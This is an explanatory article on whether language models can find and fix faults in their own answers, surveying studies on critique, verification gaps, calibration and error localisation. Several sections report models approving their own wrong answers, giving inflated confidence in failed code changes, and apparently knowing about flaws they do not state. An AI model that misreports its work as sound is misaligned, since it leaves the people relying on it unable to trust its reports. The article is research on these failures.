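# Self-critique by language models: can a model find and fix the faults in its own answers?

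## What is self-critique, and why might it work?

Self-critique is a procedure in which a language model describes the faults in its own answer. The model usually then writes a new answer, called the revision. Suppose a person asks a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, and the model answers 12:05. The person asks the model to criticise that answer, and it writes that 40 minutes and 35 minutes make 75 minutes, which is an hour and 15 minutes, not an hour and 5. The person then asks for a corrected answer, and the model writes 12:15, which is correct.

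The person made two requests but gave no information about trains or minutes, so the model found its own error. People use the procedure by hand in ordinary chats, and developers build it into software. Some developers also train models on the revisions, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in a method called Constitutional AI. All of these uses depend on the critique being right reasonably often, and there are decent arguments for and against expecting that.

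### How a model comes to follow the request

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

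$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In ordinary generation, a model never goes back to change a token, and each new token depends on the ones before it. The model writes a critique the same way, by continuing a text that now contains the question, the answer and the request for criticism. No separate component inspects the calculation behind the first answer.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge collection of text. That collection contains a great deal of criticism, such as book reviews, marked homework and programmers' comments on each other's code, so a pretrained model can already continue a text that looks like a critique. But it does not reliably carry out requests. After the words "criticise your last answer", it might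 write another instruction, as if continuing an exam paper.

Developers deal with this through instruction tuning, in which they train the model further, on examples of requests with good responses or on ratings of responses, until it follows written requests. The usual way to use ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers use the comparisons to train a preference model, which can score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

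The examples and ratings used in instruction tuning cover many kinds of request, such as summarising an article, translating a letter or finding the mistakes in an email. "Criticise your last answer" is another such writing task, applied to the model's own text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats written criticism as ordinary text generation, which needs a prompt but no change to the model's design. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that instruction-tuned models wrote surprisingly helpful critiques with no training on the task. But instruction tuning explains much less about whether a critique is true than about why a model writes one when asked. A model that follows requests well will tend to list faults even in a flawless answer.

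### Noticing, describing and repairing

In the train exchange the model did three different things, and a model can be good at one of them and poor at another.

| Ability | What the model receives | What it produces | In the train example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Question and answer | A verdict: faulty or not | 12:05 is wrong |
| Describing | Question and answer | A critique in words | The minutes add up to 75, so 15 remain after the hour |
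| Repairing | Question, answer and critique | A new answer | 12:15 |

Noticing needs no explanation at all, and researchers can read it off as a number. Saunders and colleagues asked the model whether an answer had any flaws and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

A score near 1 means that the model strongly favours the answer "there is a flaw", whatever it would write if asked for details. Developers can also use the score to decide whether to request a critique at all, which helps reduce invented faults.

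Describing a fault is probably harder than noticing it in most cases. Saunders and colleagues use the example that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to say how, to explain why a model's verdicts might be better than its critiques. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that write out their assessments have often done worse than models that only assign a score, because generation is harder than classification. But writing out a critique also lets the model work through the problem, which may improve its verdict.

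Repairing can also succeed or fail independently of the other two. A model may describe the slip in the minutes perfectly and still write 13:15, so a correct critique does not guarantee a better answer. It may also improve an answer without writing a critique, if asked only for a better version, so an improved answer does not prove that the critique was right.

### Feedback from inside and from outside

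In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call revision "intrinsic self-correction" when the model gets no outside information about whether its first answer was right. Their procedure has the same three steps as the train example. In one of their critique requests, they tell the model that the answer may be correct or incorrect, then ask it to "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." The neutral wording matters because a request that presupposed a mistake would push the model to change right answers as well as wrong ones.

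External feedback is information from outside the model, such as the result of running a program, a search result or a person's comment. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), an early survey of the field, also counts the output of other trained models as external. Any of these can do part of the model's job of finding and fixing faults. If the person in the example had replied "no, that's wrong", the model would not have had to notice the error itself.

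How much such a hint reveals depends on the question. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that even a very simple program can solve a multiple-choice question with *n* options after at most *n* − 1 rejections, as long as it never repeats an answer. With two options, a single rejection reveals the answer. Gains from external feedback therefore do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes this caution central to its case for studying revision without outside help.

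Even when external feedback reveals a fault, the model still has to diagnose it. A failed software test shows that the program is faulty, but often little more. In the typical failure described in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the model receives accurate output from a tool but blames the wrong cause. Many questions have no such tool, which is the main practical reason to care about intrinsic self-critique, which uses no external feedback.

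### Why checking might be easier than producing

The standard reason to expect success is that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. Logic formulas give the cleanest example. Take four statements *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either true or false, and look for values that make the following formula true (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

$$(a\lor b\lor\lnot c)\;\land\;(\lnot a\lor b\lor d)\;\land\;(\lnot b\lor\lnot c\lor d)\;\land\;(a\lor c\lor d)$$

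Each bracket is a clause, and a solution must make at least one item in every clause true. Suppose a model proposes that *c* is true and the other three are false. Checking the clauses in turn shows that the first one fails, because *a*, *b* and ¬*c* are all false. "The first clause fails" is a complete critique, and anyone can confirm it by looking up three values.

A larger formula with 100 statements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it has 400 clauses, checking one proposed combination takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Finding a combination that works can take far longer, because on the hardest formulas the running time of every known practical method grows extremely fast as the number of statements increases.

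Nobody has proved that finding an answer must be harder than checking one, which is the open problem called P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) said he was 96% confident that finding is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time to solve such formulas must grow exponentially with the number of statements. This makes no practical difference here because, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that fits in the memory of any computer.

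In the small formula, changing *a*, *b* or *c* alone fixes the first clause but breaks another. One repair that works is to make both *a* and *d* true. So for logic formulas, noticing and describing a fault take little computation, but repairing it can be about as hard as solving the original problem.

Even if a problem is easier to check than to solve, checking may not be easier for a language model, which learned both skills from text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers models that score an answer by how much its probability has risen during further training. It proves that such a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its probability of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. For example, a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct solution could become a reliable checker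 while that chance rises only to a few in a billion. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that ordinary instruction tuning brings it about.

Experiments also support this, at least for facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten differently worded sentences for each. They then asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether proposed cures, some right and some wrong, were correct. The models consistently became able to judge a candidate before they could produce the answer. For a while, a model could judge well above chance but produce almost no correct answers.

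This is real support, but it applies less directly to self-critique because the experimenters chose the incorrect candidate answers themselves. In self-critique, the candidate is the model's own output, usually an answer to which the model has already given a fairly high probability. "The capital of France is Banana" is easy to reject, as Davidson and colleagues remark, and "the capital of France is London" is harder. A model's own mistakes will mostly be plausible ones, like London, that are harder to reject.

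The argument also requires a task whose answers are easy to check, and many tasks are not like that. The natural way to check the train's arrival time, for example, is to do the sum again. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and concluded that, for the models of that time, recognising errors was easier than avoiding them only where checking was exceptionally easy. One of their examples is a request to name some politicians born in New York, since the model can check each person's birthplace separately. Saunders and colleagues give the contrasting example of a proposal for solving climate change, which is hard to judge because doing so raises complex economic questions.

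Even when a quick check exists, a model may not run it. It can write "every clause holds" without going through the clauses. Stechly and colleagues had a broader reason for doubting that models run such checks. They argued that a problem's difficulty should hardly matter to a system that works by something like approximate retrieval. That description no longer fits well, because Aaronson reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems have each proved a conjecture in complexity theory that dates from the 1970s, and retrieval cannot supply a proof that nobody had written.

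### Why a model might miss its own mistakes

The argument against self-critique is that a model that could tell its answer was wrong would presumably not have given it. Huang and colleagues suggest that, with a good model and a well-written question, the first answer should already be the best available under the model's usual way of picking tokens. Asking for criticism adds text but no new information about the problem, so it may only lead the model away from that answer.

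This assumes that whatever the model can use when it reads an answer was already available when it wrote the answer. For text produced one token at a time that is often false. A model writes its opening sentence before the ninth sentence exists, and a contradiction between the two becomes visible only once both are there. Chance plays a part as well. If a model would give 12:15 in eight attempts out of ten, then 12:05 was a slip, and working through the minutes again has a good chance of exposing it. (The objection gains some force when a model writes out long working before it answers, since much of the checking can happen there.)

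The objection that critic and author share the same gaps in knowledge is harder to answer. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace for a politician, that error will shape both its answer and its critique. Tayal and colleagues write that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, feedback from the model itself cannot identify the missing information. Davidson and colleagues saw this when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When too little text about a fact existed, the models could neither produce the fact nor judge whether it was correct. Models can even be worse at checking answers than at giving them. After the same researchers retrained their open models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

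The shared-gaps objection does not always hold, because errors do not always come mainly from missing knowledge, and a gap that spoils the answer does not always spoil the critique equally. In the train example, the model slipped on arithmetic it could do, and with the invented diseases, there was a stage at which a model could recognise a fact it could not yet recall. A model critiquing its own answer also still has everything it learned, including whatever it failed to use the first time. How much self-critique can achieve on a given task therefore depends heavily on what share of the model's errors are failures to use what it has learned, and there is no reason to expect that share to be the same for train times as for lottery numbers.

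## How well do models find flaws in their own answers?

The first thorough test dates from June 2022, when Saunders and colleagues trained OpenAI models to answer questions, criticise the answers and rewrite them. Those models resembled GPT-3 and are many generations old, so their scores are out of date. The design is still worth knowing because it separately measured how well the same model noticed, described and repaired flaws, while most newer studies measure only noticing.

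### One model, six tasks

The researchers worked mainly with topic-based summaries, in which the model summarises the parts of a passage about one topic. Contractors wrote over 6,000 such questions, with summaries, on over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and other web pages. They avoided topics that could be covered by a keyword search, and usually included one that the passage did not cover. Contractors also supplied examples for five other tasks, and the researchers trained each model on all six tasks together.

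| Task | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Answer |
| Judging the answer | Question and answer | Whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Question and answer | A flaw, in words |
| Judging the critique | Question, answer and critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Revision with a critique | Question, answer and critique | A new answer that deals with the critique |
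| Direct revision | Question and answer | A better answer |

In one example, the task is to name the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. The story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The first answer, a medieval kingdom, omits that the setting is a video game. The critique correctly identifies this omission, and the revised answer places the kingdom in Minecraft.

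One model was trained on all the tasks because, if separate models had written the answers and the critiques, a missed flaw might have meant only that the critic was the weaker model. A single model should be able to find, when it critiques an answer, any mistake it could recognise when it wrote the answer. The contractors critiqued answers written by models, so the model learned from the kind of mistake that models make.

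### How good the critiques were

To compare critics, labellers rated critiques of answers in which people had found a flaw. Instruction-tuned models built like InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did surprisingly well without training on the task. The best of the specially trained models gave helpful critiques more often, but human critiques were still substantially more helpful than those from either kind of model.

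A critique could count as helpful even if it only corrected a spelling mistake. In one sample, the largest model had summarised a politician's views on human rights and written "principals" for "principles". All five of its distinct critiques were about that word. Three gave the right spelling, and two wrongly asked for an extra letter. When the model scored its own critiques for helpfulness, it gave the three good ones between 0.58 and 0.73 and the two bad ones less than 0.16, which matched the labeller's verdicts.

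Larger models could write helpful critiques for a greater share of their own flawed answers, even though the flaws were harder for any given critic to point out. Labellers also found fewer of the larger models' answers flawed, with nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the best model's answers, compared with fewer than 15% of the worst model's.

Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think that this trend was fundamental. The trend was less clear on puzzles with known solutions, and they did not know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning, which they had not used. A separate experiment that gave labellers model critiques also showed that they missed some flaws when working alone. If they missed more in the larger models' answers, that could have distorted the comparison.

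### Whether the critiques improved the answers

A critique that finds a real flaw should help a model write a better answer. To test this, the researchers compared revisions written with a critique to revisions written without one, and measured how often each kind beat the original answer. They also let the model write eight critiques and use the one it scored as most helpful, or write eight revisions without critiques and keep the one it rated least likely to have a flaw. The model could keep the original answer if it rated the revision as worse.

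Large models improved their answers both when they revised them directly and when they revised them using a critique. Small models gained little or nothing, and they did exceptionally badly with critiques when they had to keep their revisions. Even in large models, revising with a critique beat direct revision only when the model had picked the best of several critiques.

The model could have used the computation for eight critiques in other ways. Writing eight new answers and keeping the best one worked about as well. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best may have worked better, though the results were noisy. In these models, much of the benefit seems to have come from selection, which needs only the ability to notice flaws, and little came from the text of the critiques.

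### The gap between noticing and describing

The study's most discussed result concerns flaws that a model could detect but did not describe. Measuring this is awkward, because an answer, a yes-or-no verdict and a written critique have no common scale. Saunders and colleagues got around the problem by using each ability to choose between two answers to the same question, and then asking how good the chosen answers were:

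- **Generating (G):** take one answer at random.
- **Discriminating (D):** write two answers and keep the one that the model scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critiquing (C):** write two answers and a critique of each, have a person judge how valid and severe each critique is, and keep the answer that comes off better.

The gaps are differences in the quality of the chosen answers:

$$\text{GD gap}=D-G,\qquad \text{GC gap}=C-G,\qquad \text{CD gap}=D-C$$

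One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the same pair, with a tie counting as half a win. Random choice scores 50%. Perfect choice scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the chosen answer itself, which is a tie. With *N* answers instead of two, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

The GD and GC gaps were positive wherever the models could do the task at all, so both the verdicts and the critiques helped identify better answers. The CD gap was also positive for summaries and logic formulas, so the verdicts picked better answers than the critiques did. For summaries, the CD gap was about the same size in small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short public account of the study, interpreted the gap as a sign that models know about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate".

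The method favors critiques because a person discards the false ones, while nobody corrects the verdicts. That advantage makes the positive gap more convincing, and it may explain why the gap was negative for six-digit addition and reading comprehension, where critiques did better than verdicts. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the choice, but it still seemed to fall short of the model's own verdicts.

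The model may not have had a specific, unstated critique behind each correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to have more flaws. It could then correctly predict that a summary was flawed without detecting the flaw itself, and better training in critique would have no unstated critique to bring out.

Researchers now usually use the term "generation-verification gap" instead of "GD gap". Davidson and colleagues point out that the newer term covers several different phenomena, so a result about facts may not carry over to logic formulas.

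### Estimating the chance of being right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, released a month after the OpenAI study, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could estimate the chance that their own answers were true. They showed the model a question and its own proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability the model assigned to "True", which they called P(True).

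Such estimates can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being right are right. They discriminate if right answers get higher estimates than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for finding errors. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

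The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, completing a passage and writing short programs. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, though the examples helped less in telling right answers from wrong ones. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. That advantage grew with model size, as did the models' accuracy.

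Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. In one prompt, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The model sees five "brainstormed ideas", two of which are Thomas Jefferson, and then judges the proposed answer, James Monroe. Showing the attempts worked well for short answers and less well for programs and mathematics. Judging its own answers still seemed harder for a model than judging options that people had written, and the answers of smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify.

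Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would know the answer, or P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.61 on passage completion, a task left out of this training. Much of what the model had learned about its own knowledge did not transfer to another kind of question.

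Most of these models had no instruction tuning, which limits how far the results apply to the assistants that people use. In a quick experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this.

### Newer models still approve too much

Since 2022, models have become much better at finding faults in difficult work, but they still tend to approve their own. The clearest evidence of the improvement comes from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from 200 of the proofs, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

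Twenty-nine models graded the same steps. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct steps it passed and the share of wrong steps it caught, so a model that passed every step would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 54% because it passed almost every step. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and GPT-5 scored 71% on that task.

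These scores cover proofs by all three models. On nearly every problem, when each model graded its own proofs, it agreed with the mathematicians on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would agree with them on exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that self-grading was better than approving everything. Pandit and colleagues go further and read it as a sign that checking is easier than solving. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's proofs, which suggests that Gemini's errors were harder to see.

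The same problem affects a more favorable result in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). GPT-5.4, the stronger model that served as judge, agreed with the verdicts of eight models acting as critics between 88% and 96% of the time, including those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly. A single agreement rate combines errors caught with correct answers accepted, so a critic can score well by always giving the same verdict if most answers deserve it.

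In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, over 7,000 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, for every 1,000 questions it would object to about 93 answers, 78 of them actually wrong, and approve about 167 wrong answers. Its objections were therefore much stronger evidence about an answer than its approvals.

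Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the experimenters supplied, even plausible ones. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after allowing for how lenient each model was in general. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models solve problems in invented physics, such as a world where force equals mass times velocity, and then review their work. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error, the review reported none. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the others.

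Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a gap between what a newer model detects and what it states. They trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity just after each answer, before Gemma was asked to check it. Among wrong answers, the classifier predicted which ones Gemma would later reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from Gemma's outputs.

The classifier's result shows that something close to Gemma's verdict already exists before anyone asks for it. It does not show that Gemma recognised the errors it approved, because the classifier predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. Another result is better evidence that Gemma has information it does not state, though the effect is smaller. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, its internal activity predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while its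 outputs predicted this no better than chance.

### Stated confidence

Many developers want models to say how sure they are, so that people can check the doubtful answers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools) changed the code. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance that the change worked, and could read the code but not run it.

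| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, review told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After ordinary review, the estimates were far too high and barely differed between working and broken changes. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount whether or not the change worked, so they separated working changes from broken ones no better than before. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on broken changes, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

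In one case, a critique improved the verdict on a one-line fix that had failed. An ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of working because it looked consistent with the surrounding code. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

Results are better on some short questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

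$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875. The comparison with people rests on that one volunteer, and the score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure self-knowledge alone. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can recognise that it is guessing on such questions more easily than it can spot a mistake in its own reasoning.

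More recent models are still often confident in their wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. GPT-5.6 rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, while the estimates from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more.

Estimates before an attempt can be just as inflated and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Some of the excess probably comes from the selection, since choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor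 overestimates.

The model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve.

### Critiques in words

Nearly all these newer results concern verdicts or probabilities, and a right verdict does not guarantee a good critique. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for treating a correct verdict as a good critique. If a model correctly says that a solution is wrong, that benchmark counts the critique as good even if the model describes a fault that does not exist.

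In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether it had enough evidence. On a combined score, GPT-5.2 got 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. This is a large change from 2022, when human critiques of simple summaries were clearly better than the models'.

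GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but its correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The format may also have helped it, because the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine and so had more room for minor points.

The model was reviewing other people's papers, however, so the study does not test self-critique. A current model can evidently describe faults well when it finds them. It is still unclear whether it now describes most of the faults it can detect in its own answers, because none of these newer studies repeats the 2022 comparison between a model's verdicts and its written critiques.

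## Why do models miss or mishandle their own mistakes?

When Gemma checked its own trivia answers, it approved 68% of the wrong ones. We can't tell from this figure whether the model failed to really re-examine those answers or re-examined them and missed the faults. In other cases, a model finds the fault but repairs it badly. Researchers have separated these failures by giving the model everything it needs except the ability they want to test.

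### Errors in the model's own turn

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. To tell these apart, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues a reply of its own that already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. The two versions differ only in the markers that show whose turn it is. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it has the knowledge to fix the error but isn't using it.

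Tsui ran the test on 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning. The errors came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes by language models. The "blind spot" is the share of a model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's turn}}$$

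Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer to 65.2% of the school problems when the error was the user's but only 1.9% when the error was its own, a relative drop, or "blind spot", of 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across all models and problem sets. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
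|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

"But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the test did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui's explanation is that instruction tuning gives models few examples of self-correction. People who write example answers polish them, and raters prefer polished answers. In five common instruction-tuning datasets, the median response contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", and at least 95% of responses contain no more than one. In two large collections of text by reasoning models (models trained to write out long working before they answer), the median response contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

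To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of that drop reflects the model becoming worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three problem sets. But its success after an error in its own turn also rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on the school problems. Since over 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, the model seems to have gained a new habit more than new knowledge. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% with long working, 4.5% without it, and 79.3% without it but with "Wait" added.

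I would not attribute all of this to ownership, and neither does Tsui, who limits the claim to the roles in a conversation. A user who sends a sum with an answer probably wants it checked, while there is an obvious reason for a model to stop once it has stated an answer. The blind spot therefore better explains why models seldom correct themselves unprompted than why they fail when asked for a critique, since that request already tells them to check the answer.

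Most of the errors were also not the model's own. When Tsui moved errors that three small models had actually made into the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, but who appeared to have made the errors does not explain why they missed the rest.

### Finding the faulty step

A model that rechecks an answer may still miss the mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle by PaLM 2, a Google model. In one puzzle, PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step, but its final answer included the word and was correct. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4,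 the best of five models tested, correctly identified the first faulty step, or reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

The researchers then supplied the location of the first mistake in each solution. Software cut the solution just before that point and had PaLM 2 write a different next step and finish the solution. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Cutting at a random step fixed 5% to 22%, so using the true location helped considerably more than a second attempt alone. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was finding mistakes, not correcting them.

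In this experiment, PaLM 2 was not told what its mistake was, or even that it had made one. It tried again from a point before which everything was correct. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, remark that this takes no ability beyond the one that produced the first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that locating mistakes was a bottleneck in 2023, but weaker evidence that models could repair a fault they understood.

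These figures are now out of date. In the olympiad proofs described earlier, GPT-5 found the first wrong step in 71% of cases. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6-Astra marked errors in other models' reasoning without seeing the right answers. A second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of 48 sampled errors as genuine and accepted 33 of the 42 repairs that GPT-6-Astra proposed for them. This check could measure false alarms but not missed errors, because it sampled only errors that GPT-6-Astra had marked.

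Mistakes are still much harder for models to find in long tasks. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in runs by AI agents, then asked six models to find it. The runs averaged about 30 steps. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed programming runs and 32.3% of failed runs at a computer terminal. On scientific runs of about ten steps, the best result was 63.2%. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their makers have since replaced, so today's best models may do better.

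The models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step of the first error in 21.9% of the programming runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. One likely reason they missed the exact step is that errors tend to follow one another. In programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so there are many later errors that a judge could mistake for the first. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) gives the same explanation for a similar gap: Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

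Most of these results concern other models' work, but Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models on their own wrong answers. They told the models that the answers were wrong, so the models only had to locate the first mistake. When the models had written their reasoning as one continuous text, they tended to point too late, and only 30–45% of their attempts placed the error at or before the true first mistake. When software had made them write one numbered step at a time, the figure was 60–80%. Restarting from a point before the first mistake was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it.

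A model could score well on this measure by always picking the first step as the mistake, but the larger models did not do this, since their choices clustered around the reference location. That location came from three other models, which agreed unanimously only 51% of the time, so the comparison between the two formats is more trustworthy than the percentages. The result is still encouraging because numbering the steps takes almost no effort and needs no training.

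### Acting on exact feedback

Agents can recover from mistakes they initially overlook, and they can fail a task even when they notice their mistake. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. Agents working at a terminal usually noticed their mistake but completed the task only 19% of the time. The researchers treat this contrast as provisional because it rests on smaller samples than their other results.

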